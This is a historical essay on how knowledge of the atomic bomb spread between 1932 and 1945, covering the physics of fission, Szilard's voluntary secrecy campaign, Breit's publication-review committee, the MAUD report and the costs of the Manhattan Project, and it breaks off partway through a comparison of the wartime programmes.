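# Nuclear weapons and the limits of secrecy: how knowledge of the bomb spread, and what has been learned about controlling dual-use technology

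## What an atomic bomb requires, and the discoveries behind it

An atomic bomb is a weapon that takes its energy from nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two of them on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949, Britain by 1952, France by 1960 and China by 1964. The American government had kept the design, the factories and the project's existence secret, but most of the underlying physics was public because scientists in several countries had worked it out in open journals in the 1930s. Fission is also a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The reactors that make material for bombs are closely related to those that make electricity. How far secrecy could slow proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, depends on what a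 bomb-maker has to know and possess.

### Fission, the chain reaction and the two materials

The nucleus of an atom contains positively charged protons and uncharged neutrons. Atoms of one element all have the same number of protons but can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7 per cent of the lighter uranium-235. A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it in two. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass appears as energy. Each split nucleus releases about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts from the most energetic chemical reactions.

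A single fission is still far too small to notice. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), a history from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts the necessary scaling-up at more than 20 orders of magnitude, a factor of over one followed by 20 zeros. This can be done with a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n rounds, one fission has led to kⁿ fissions. The reaction dies away if k is below one, runs steadily if k is exactly one, and grows if k is above one. With k at two, 67 rounds are enough to pass 20 orders of magnitude. Uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons per fission, but many of them cause no further fission. Some escape through the surface, impurities absorb others, and uranium itself captures some without splitting.

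In a reactor, each fission causes, on average, one more. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. In a bomb, fissions must multiply fast enough to release the explosive energy before the heat blows the material apart. Natural uranium cannot sustain such a reaction, so a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which can and are therefore called fissile materials.

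Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are produced in different ways. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7 per cent. The two isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by repeatedly exploiting the slight difference in their mass. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and then decays through neptunium into plutonium-239. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it, though the radiation is so dangerous that the Americans had to run their extraction plant by remote control. This easier separation is partly offset by a harder weapon design. A uranium-235 bomb can use a fairly simple gun-type mechanism, but in plutonium the reaction would start too early for that, so the designers had to use implosion, a much harder method that compresses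 the core with explosives.

Most of the labour goes into producing the fissile material. In Ord's breakdown of American spending, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the site of the enrichment plants, took 60 per cent, and Hanford in Washington State, the site of the plutonium reactors, took 20. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both bombs, took 4. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* dates the first working reactor to December 1942 and the start of uranium-235 production at Oak Ridge to 1944. Ord warns that money is an imperfect measure of difficulty. He distinguishes "insight" from "grind", the steady progress that money and lower-skilled labour can buy, and points out that scientists cost little to hire but that no country could have found many more first-rate ones during the war. Still, producing the material took far more grind than designing the bombs. Niels Bohr,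 the Danish theorist, foresaw the scale of the work in April 1939, when he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country".

### From the neutron to fission, 1932–1938

People talked about the energy inside atoms for decades before anyone knew how to release it. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced this talk back to the first years of the twentieth century. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a store of explosives awaiting a detonator, and in 1914 H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel.

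James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932 at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Because a neutron has no charge, it can reach a nucleus that would repel a proton. Chadwick's colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons the same year, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Ernest Rutherford, the head of the laboratory, was referring to this energy loss when he told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was talking "moonshine".

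Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when Hitler came to power, took the remark as a challenge. According to the US Department of Energy's biography *Leo Szilard*, he realized that same month, while crossing a London street, that an element releasing more than one neutron for every neutron it absorbed might make a chain reaction possible, and with it an atomic bomb. He did not know which element would do this and wrongly suspected beryllium. Few British physicists wanted to help, and he told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office over a related scheme. From the spring of 1934 he filed patents on the idea, and he assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty so that nobody would publish it. In the last days of 1938 indium, another candidate, also proved unsuitable, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

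The right element, uranium, was already in laboratories. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and found that slow neutrons worked better than fast ones. Uranium gave a confusing mixture of radioactive products, which the group took for new elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but she offered no proof and hardly anyone took notice. Fermi's interpretation stood for four years, while the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann and the physicist Lise Meitner worked in Berlin to identify the products.

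In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann were trying to isolate what they believed to be radium. Following the standard procedure, they added barium, which behaves much like radium and carries it out of solution, and then tried to separate the two, but the radioactivity stayed with the barium. As chemists they had to conclude that the substance was barium, an element far too light to come from uranium by any known process, and they wrote that this went against all previous experience in nuclear physics. Meitner, who had fled to Sweden that summer, worked out an explanation with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. A neutron could set a uranium nucleus wobbling like a drop of liquid until it pinched at the middle and split, and the loss of mass accounted for the energy released. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr said they had all been fools not to see it before. Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen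 on 13 January 1939. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* describes fission as "a totally unanticipated phenomenon".

### How many people saw the chain reaction

Bohr carried the news to America, where it got out at a Princeton journal club on 16 January. A team at Columbia University confirmed fission on the 25th, and two more laboratories, in Washington and Baltimore, did so on the 28th. Luis Alvarez of Berkeley read about the discovery in a newspaper and saw the fission pulses himself the next day. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris also confirmed fission.

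The discovery of fission quickly led physicists to the idea of a chain reaction. Ord reports that Fermi at Columbia, Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley each saw the possibility independently, all within about a week. Oppenheimer had at first tried to prove to Alvarez that fission could not happen. Within minutes of seeing the pulses, he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs. In Copenhagen, Christian Møller suggested a chain reaction to his colleague Frisch, who thought the idea must be wrong because otherwise the world's uranium deposits could not still exist. Szilard needed no prompting. He cabled London to disregard his letter about the patent and began a campaign to keep physicists quiet.

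Ord contrasts this rush with the six years before it, when by his count only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction: Szilard, and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. That count is probably too low. Badash and colleagues quote the laboratory notebook of John Dunning, the leader of the Columbia experiment, who wrote on 26 January 1939 that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932-35". Dunning wrote this after the discovery of fission, and hindsight may have shaped his memory, so his note is weaker evidence than Szilard's patents. But Joliot-Curie had also spoken of explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture, though he did not mention neutrons. Physicists were already considering chain reactions before fission was discovered, but they did not know of a reaction that could sustain one.

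Badash and colleagues conclude that there was no chance of suppressing the news by late January 1939, because independent and simultaneous discovery is common in science. The history of the chain reaction supports this, but the rule does not hold for every step. Fission had gone unrecognised for four years in the data of some of the best laboratories in the world, and a published suggestion of the correct answer made no difference. The discovery of fission in December 1938 turned the chain reaction from a hard idea into an easy one, so silence about it could have held only if Hahn and Strassmann had been silent too.

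### Ord's diagram of prerequisites

Knowing that a chain reaction might work was a long way from having a bomb. Ord drew up a diagram of what lay between, in which some boxes stand in a column, meaning that a bomb-maker needs all of them, and others stand side by side, meaning that any one will do. In words, and slightly shortened, it runs like this:

- bomb = fission AND chain reaction AND major political commitment AND (uranium bomb OR plutonium bomb)
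- uranium bomb = the idea of it AND natural uranium AND a method of separating isotopes AND a gun-type design
- plutonium bomb = the idea of it AND natural uranium AND an efficient reactor layout AND (graphite OR heavy water) AND a working reactor AND chemical extraction AND implosion

Ord lists four alternative methods of separating isotopes: the centrifuge, electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and thermal diffusion. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade, and he includes it only for completeness. Without it, the diagram shows five paths to a bomb, three through uranium and two through plutonium.

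The Allied effort to deny Germany heavy water shows that blocking one route to a bomb need not stop a programme that has another. Germany's reactor programme depended on heavy water, and the world's main plant was in Norway. After the Germans captured the plant, the Allies sabotaged it repeatedly. This hindered Germany only as long as its physicists rejected graphite, an alternative moderator, which they had measured incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure. The British made the same mistake until the Americans corrected them. The American programme relied mainly on graphite, so losing heavy water would have done it little harm, and it was also enriching uranium in case plutonium failed altogether.

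All five paths include the boxes for fission and the chain reaction, both public by the end of April 1939. They also all require natural uranium, the only physical ingredient they share, and a government willing to pay. Ord grades the difficulty of every box from "easy", which means almost any major power could do it within a year, to "extreme", which means many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He bases the grades on how the American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese programmes fared during the war, so they describe the 1940s and can go out of date. For instance, the American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges, but small groups made them work after the war using engineering that had existed all along. By Ord's account, centrifuges turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

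### The four things a newcomer needs

A country starting from nothing must know that a bomb is possible, know how to make one, and have the skilled people and material to do it. Secrecy affects each of these requirements differently.

Feasibility knowledge is the knowledge that a thing can be done, as distinct from how to do it. Ord calls it a single bit of information, yet one of the most important secrets of the war. He compares a government's choice to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A state that spent too little on the bomb, or spent money on something impossible, would lose the money and have no weapon. Proof that the investment can succeed changes the decision. A government can in principle hide that proof while the work is going on, but not after it has destroyed a city with the bomb. Some of this knowledge was public long before then.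 The British writer C. P. Snow argued in 1939 that there was no secret, since every large laboratory would get the same results. He was right about the physics, but Bohr and others strongly doubted that a bomb was affordable within the span of one war.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, such as measurements, theories and drawings. A state can try to keep it secret by locking documents away and forbidding publication, but someone may steal the documents or have the same idea independently. In May 1940, American physicists worked out that reactors should produce plutonium and that plutonium should work in a bomb, and they kept this secret. According to Ord, German physicists reached the same conclusion in July 1940 and British physicists by early 1941, while the Soviet programme learned of it only in 1943, from spies. American secrecy therefore did not keep the idea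 from Germany or Britain, but it may have delayed the Soviet Union by almost three years.

A bomb also requires tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice or from one another and that documents do not convey. In a 1959 interview, for example, Meitner said that Hahn and Strassmann had done chemistry in 1938 that nobody else could do at the time, and that the Americans learned it later. Classifying documents does little to protect such skill. A state that wants to keep it at home has to restrict whom skilled people work for, whom they train and where they travel.

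Secrecy can hide a factory, or a purchase of ore from competing buyers, but it cannot make material scarce. Denying material to others takes physical and commercial control, which the United States and Britain also sought. By the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. This hindered the Soviet Union, which had little uranium of its own readily available, but it could not do so permanently because low-grade ore is too abundant for any country to control the supply.

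## Physicists try to withhold their results, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard had wanted physicists to agree on secrecy since well before the discovery of fission. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. He feared that people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". As the historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the leading British physicists gave him little help because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was with the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from his patents and found secrecy alien to science.

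Fission made a chain reaction plausible, and in 1939 he tried again to have results withheld. He most wanted to keep secret whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. Few laboratories could find out, because it required distinguishing a few new neutrons from the many used to cause the fissions.

### Szilard, Fermi and the first measurements

Szilard was living in New York without a post when he heard about fission. He wanted to warn Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the two people he thought most likely to look for neutrons from fission, but a fever kept him in bed, and Fermi meanwhile discussed the idea at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe what followed. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi to keep quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him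 why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if one may die of it. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie as a precaution, so that he would understand a cable that might follow in a few weeks. He warned that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had not decided. Szilard later remembered telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if the neutrons were found, but he had not written that in the letter.

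Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on fission and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not bring up secrecy. The French therefore knew they had a competitor and had no reason to think he would withhold his results. No cable came, and Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's two main collaborators, recalled that they assumed Szilard's friends had dropped the idea.

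In New York, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew and rented a gram of radium to make a neutron source. On the afternoon of 3 March, he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons released by fission. Fermi's group also detected them, with a different experiment. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day.

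Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington a few days later to decide whether the journal should print the papers. Szilard and Teller were against it. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's decision. Then they learned that Joliot's team had reported the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. He argued that if the Americans withheld their results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise only the Americans would see the other side's work. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

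### The proposed agreement and Joliot's refusal

While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to arrange the agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his friend Hans Halban, Joliot's other collaborator. He proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but that the journals delay printing them until everyone was sure publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

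Support came quickly. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to help, and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers on fission. John Tate, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States as editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, thought a devastating explosion very unlikely, and thought it difficult or impossible to hide important results from military experts when so much was already public. He agreed anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once.

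The French replied on about 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium on 24 February. That report concerned the Carnegie group's delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too scarce to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and favored publishing now. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official account, also traces the refusal to a single paper, sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had agreed to the proposal.

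In a letter to Szilard of 19 April, Joliot wrote that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to take up the question. He said his only reasons were that other people were working on it and that newspapers and journals had already explained the energy it might yield.

His colleagues later recalled several more reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team also feared that rivals would publish first, and that without priority they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power, their main interest. They expected no bomb for many years, if ever, because they were imagining one made from tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked. As far as they could tell, the scheme came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests they might have found it more plausible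 if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. Joliot could hardly cite priority and money to a man who was asking him to give them up, so these recollections probably include some reasons that his letter left out.

Pegram now decided that Columbia should publish. Szilard later blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had learned that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew of the Columbia results, and had concluded that the news was out. But Goldhaber knew only because Szilard had told him under a pledge of secrecy. Szilard's cable to Joliot at the time gives a simpler explanation, that the Americans had decided to publish after receiving Joliot's answer.

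### How governments reacted

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. This was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

In Britain, George Thomson warned the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote independently to the War Office. German officials and physicists held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April. The paper may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure of this.

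The American government was slower to take an interest. Fermi briefed the Navy in March, before the French figure appeared, at a meeting Pegram had arranged. The Navy only asked him to keep it informed. Szilard heard that one of the Navy's advisers had telephoned a colleague afterwards to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

Weart concludes that the attempt at secrecy came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. He has a point, since by his account only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing such experiments that March. But the agreement would have left out Germany and the Soviet Union, whose physicists were competent and already knew about fission. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in Germany, the Soviet Union, America and France all worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator, and none of them published it. Silence in the spring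 might have delayed the first official programmes by some months, but probably not much longer unless nobody in Berlin or Leningrad had thought of looking for the neutrons.

### The second attempt

In July Szilard wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions. He thought physicists might still stop certain kinds of publication later, as "a sort of second line of defense". He was still publishing himself, and in August the *Physical Review* printed his paper with Fermi and Herbert Anderson on chain reactions in uranium and water. When war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States and Soviet Union continued.

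Szilard hoped that the American government would impose secrecy. President Roosevelt had set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after receiving a letter signed by Albert Einstein. Szilard told Briggs that young physicists should not have to sacrifice their reputations without compensation. He proposed a fund to supplement their salaries, but nothing came of the proposal. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's rare meetings suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

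By then Szilard had begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on chain reactions in uranium and graphite, and asked the editor to delay printing it. He also used the paper to press the government, which had done almost nothing for months. He planned to publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action, and Einstein supported this plan in a letter that reached Roosevelt. In late April Szilard persuaded Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

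Fermi and Anderson next measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which would decide whether graphite could serve as a moderator. They found that it absorbs very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper that set out the plutonium route. Turner regarded it as a way to get energy from uranium-238, the common isotope. According to Ord, it was Szilard who saw the greater advantage of not having to separate isotopes. Szilard asked him to delay publication, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way when it had not yet begun. Turner agreed.

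Relying on one man to persuade authors to withhold papers was precarious. Turner had asked Szilard's advice only because Szilard was known to worry about secrecy. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed the problem at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, replaced this arrangement with a procedure. He proposed censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the meeting to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium.

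Journal editors sent Breit any paper they were unsure about. He mailed it to the subcommittee's members and then told the editor whether to print it. Physicists whose papers were withheld kept their claim to priority, because Breit planned to publish the papers eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the physicists' public spirit. Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled American publication on fission, although nobody was legally obliged to cooperate. Weart adds that the physicists ran the system without government participation, but this is slightly overstated, since Smyth lists Briggs as a member of the subcommittee.

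Circumstances helped Breit a great deal. He was writing to editors as France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but Americans were now "essentially on a war basis". French and British physicists had already stopped publishing such work, so an American who withheld a paper no longer had to fear that the French would publish the same result.

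### Did silence about graphite cost Germany a reactor?

The largest claim about any of the withheld results is Weart's, that publishing Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists did their own measurements later in 1940, and in January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen mistakenly reported that carbon absorbed a substantial share of the neutrons. This error left Germany dependent on heavy water. If Fermi's value had been in print, Bothe might have checked his own.

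A Soviet paper counts against this argument. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in the *Physical Review*, a leading journal, in 1940 and that the Germans apparently did not notice. The figures were therefore available before Bothe finished. A paper signed by Fermi would have attracted more attention, so the Soviet case does not settle the matter, but it shows that publishing a figure did not ensure that the person who needed it would see it.

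Ord writes that the Germans never worked out their error, but histories of the German programme report that Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, traced the bad result to impurities in 1941. They also report that the army still preferred heavy water because it expected sufficiently pure graphite to cost too much. If so, some Germans knew that graphite could work, and Fermi's figure would have strengthened Hanle's case without answering the objection about cost. Withholding the figure may have helped keep Germany on heavy water, but the evidence does not support treating it as the cause.

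The secrecy also hindered Allied research. Joliot's collaborators were already committed to heavy water when they escaped to England in 1940, and the British, without Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in graphite, adopted the same approach.

Soviet physicists had the right value for carbon, but they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and they calculated correctly that such a mixture would not run on natural uranium. In July 1939 Szilard had found a better arrangement, with separate pieces of uranium spaced through the graphite. Soviet physicists arrived at this arrangement only in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors for natural uranium. Szilard's withheld paper on uranium and graphite, which Einstein said described a method in detail, might have helped them more than Fermi's measurement.

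### The neptunium paper and the missing names

One important result still appeared in the *Physical Review*, on 15 June 1940. In a letter, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported that they had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, which decays into plutonium. This reaction was the first step of the process that Turner had agreed to keep quiet about three weeks earlier. McMillan and Abelson were studying new elements and had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit get his system accepted.

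The paper seems to have done little damage. Ord found no sign that countries without the discovery noticed the paper at the time. Soviet physicists drew on it only in 1943, after spies had told them that plutonium mattered. The German case is less clear. German physicists thought of plutonium the month after the paper appeared, so one of them could have read it first. They also isolated neptunium themselves and published the discovery in 1942.

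Secrecy could itself reveal that work on a bomb was under way. Ord writes that the Soviets realised in 1940 that America must be working on one, because the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals. Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Soviet air force, famously made this inference when he looked for foreign work on fission and found none, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter is usually dated to April 1942, which fits the American record better than 1940 does. Breit's system started only in the middle of 1940, when few Americans were working on uranium. By 1942 war research had absorbed so many physicists that, as Smyth notes, hardly any papers were reaching Breit.

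Flerov's best evidence was that a whole subject that had filled the journals two years before had disappeared. Missing names alone could have meant that physicists were working on radar or any other war project. Breit's committee did let through papers it thought harmless, which may have made the gap less obvious at first, but it could not fill the gap when nobody was writing papers on the subject. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to avoid this problem.

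### What Szilard achieved

Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently checked them. She credits Szilard with foreseeing the bomb and getting many sensitive results withheld. She judges that, averaged over the ways events might have gone, he probably slowed the German project. But this may not have mattered much, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

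Szilard's effort also continued after Joliot's refusal, which the summary treats as largely the end of it. About a year later, Szilard withheld his own paper, and Anderson, Fermi and Turner withheld theirs, so he had more success in 1940 than the summary suggests. Contrary to the summary, the French papers did not directly cause several powers to start weapons programmes, since the research that began in 1939 was into whether fission had any use.

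In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian said he thought the secrecy campaign was more important than Szilard's patent or the Einstein letter. He granted it only "a modest amount of success" in stopping publication. Its lasting effect, in his view, was to get physicists used to reviewing one another's papers for security. The people who began this expected it to be temporary, but individual self-censorship grew into control by the journals, then into secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 into military secrecy.

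Wellerstein also observed that the failed campaign of 1939 had prompted physicists to think about weapons. To ask a colleague to withhold results, Szilard had to explain the danger. This did little harm with Joliot, who was already looking for neutrons, but would have been a serious drawback with anyone who had not yet realized why the experiment mattered.

### When voluntary silence worked

To withhold results in 1939, Szilard needed the consent of every laboratory that could count neutrons. Each had good reason to expect that another would publish, and one refusal was enough to make everyone else's restraint look pointless. By the summer of 1940 the war had stopped most foreign competitors from publishing, and a few American editors could hold back nearly all of the remaining papers. Scientists no longer had to rely on private promises, and they could expect credit for their work later.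 It also helped Breit that the people he asked already believed they were close to war.

Even then, the system depended on somebody recognising that a paper was dangerous. McMillan and Abelson did not recognise the danger of theirs, and a reviewer unaware of Turner's idea could easily have missed it too. Withholding papers also could not stop outsiders from reaching an idea independently, as the Germans were about to do with Turner's.

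## Secret wartime programmes and the race with Germany, 1940–1945

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had secret nuclear programmes during the war, but only the American one produced a bomb. Physicists in all five countries knew that a chain reaction might make an explosive. Their governments needed to know whether a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, which depended largely on how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Enrichment was so slow and costly that no country could have produced tons of it, but a rich one might produce kilograms.

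### From tons to kilograms

In May 1939, Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot in Paris, published an early estimate that an explosive chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons inside a layer that reflected escaping neutrons. No aircraft of the time could have carried a bomb that heavy. Perrin's figures were for ordinary uranium, although Ord presents them as figures for uranium-235.

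In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, estimated how much nearly pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. They assumed fast neutrons, since slow ones would not multiply the fissions quickly enough for an explosion. Their answer of a pound or two was far too low, but they were right that a bomb would not need tons. According to Ord, the American programme did not consider fast neutrons for two years, until the British explained the point.

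Frisch and Peierls (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*) told the British government that a uranium bomb could probably destroy the centre of a big city. They could not reliably estimate the cost of separating the uranium but called it "certainly not prohibitive". They thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. They still wanted Britain to build it, since they saw no defence against a German bomb except the threat of a similar one.

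When Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote their memorandum in March 1940, they had no evidence that Germany was working on a bomb. But all the theoretical data were in print, so a German could have had the same idea. They asked for secrecy in case none had, because even a rumour linking uranium separation with a bomb might start a German scientist thinking. They suggested watching German purchases of uranium and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented what they thought was the best separation method. They doubted that anyone would spot the plant itself, because they assumed it need not be large. On that assumption, failing to find a German plant proved very little. The assumption was wrong, and the Americans later had to build enormous enrichment works.

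### The MAUD report and its reception in Washington

Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to a new government committee under George Thomson. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* traces the committee's code name, MAUD, to a misunderstanding. A cable from Lise Meitner with news of Niels Bohr mentioned "Maud Ray Kent", which John Cockcroft read as an anagram of "radium taken". His reading fitted other information that the Germans were collecting radium. The committee's members learned only in 1943 that Maud Ray was a governess from Kent who had taught Bohr's son English.

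The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now considered a bomb practicable. It estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, or $20 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, since a bomb below the minimum size would not explode.

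The MAUD committee's estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb was good enough for planning, although the Hiroshima bomb contained several times as much. Its cost estimates were far too low. Ord calculates that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times the committee's figure, and that the running cost per bomb was about 70 times its estimate. The error made the project easier to recommend. It also made a German bomb look more likely than it was, because Germany could easily have afforded a plant costing £5 million.

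The British sent their reports to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, and heard almost nothing back. Oliphant flew to the United States in late August 1941, officially to discuss radar, and found that Briggs had locked the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Samuel Allison, a new member, recalled that Oliphant told the committee to stop working on power plants and concentrate on a bomb. Oliphant said a bomb would cost $25 million and Britain had neither the money nor the manpower. He then went to see Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and afterwards James Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's war research.

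Ord credits Oliphant and Lawrence with winning over Washington, but the findings Briggs kept in his safe had already reached Bush. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* shows that the American scientific liaison office in London sent Bush a draft in July, weeks before Oliphant arrived. The department's account attributes the British report's influence to the reputation of the scientists behind it and to its specific plans for a bomb. Oliphant probably did more to rouse the physicists than to inform Bush.

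Roosevelt approved an expanded effort on 9 October. Bush also asked a National Academy of Sciences committee, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, to check the British conclusions. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on 6 November that fission explosives might dominate warfare within a few years, and Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. By the time the president answered in January, Bush had put Compton, Lawrence and Harold Urey in charge of the main lines of research.

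### What the American programme cost

Large-scale spending began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project and it received the highest priority for supplies. The United States had spent $15 million in the previous three years, and Ord calculates that it spent more than 100 times as much in the next three. The total was about $1.8 billion by the end of August 1945, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of GDP.

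The project employed about 125,000 people at its height in June 1944, not counting several thousand military personnel. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so around 500,000 worked on it at some point.

Producing fissile material took more than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, while all the scientific research took only 8 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of both the money and the labour went into building the facilities, and the rest went into running them. The gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation plants at Oak Ridge each took about a quarter of the whole budget. Groves could afford both, as well as plutonium production, so the project did not depend on any one method working.

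### Why the other four programmes did not finish

The other programmes were tiny by comparison. The table draws mainly on Ord's account of them.

| Country | Scale of the wartime work | Main obstacles | Position in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 125,000 workers at the peak | Three slow years under Briggs's committee | Bombs of both types |
| Britain | A research programme, then scientists sent to America | Too little money and labour for the factories | Partner in the American project |
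| Germany | Reactor research by several separate groups | Loss of army support; reliance on heavy water | No working reactor |
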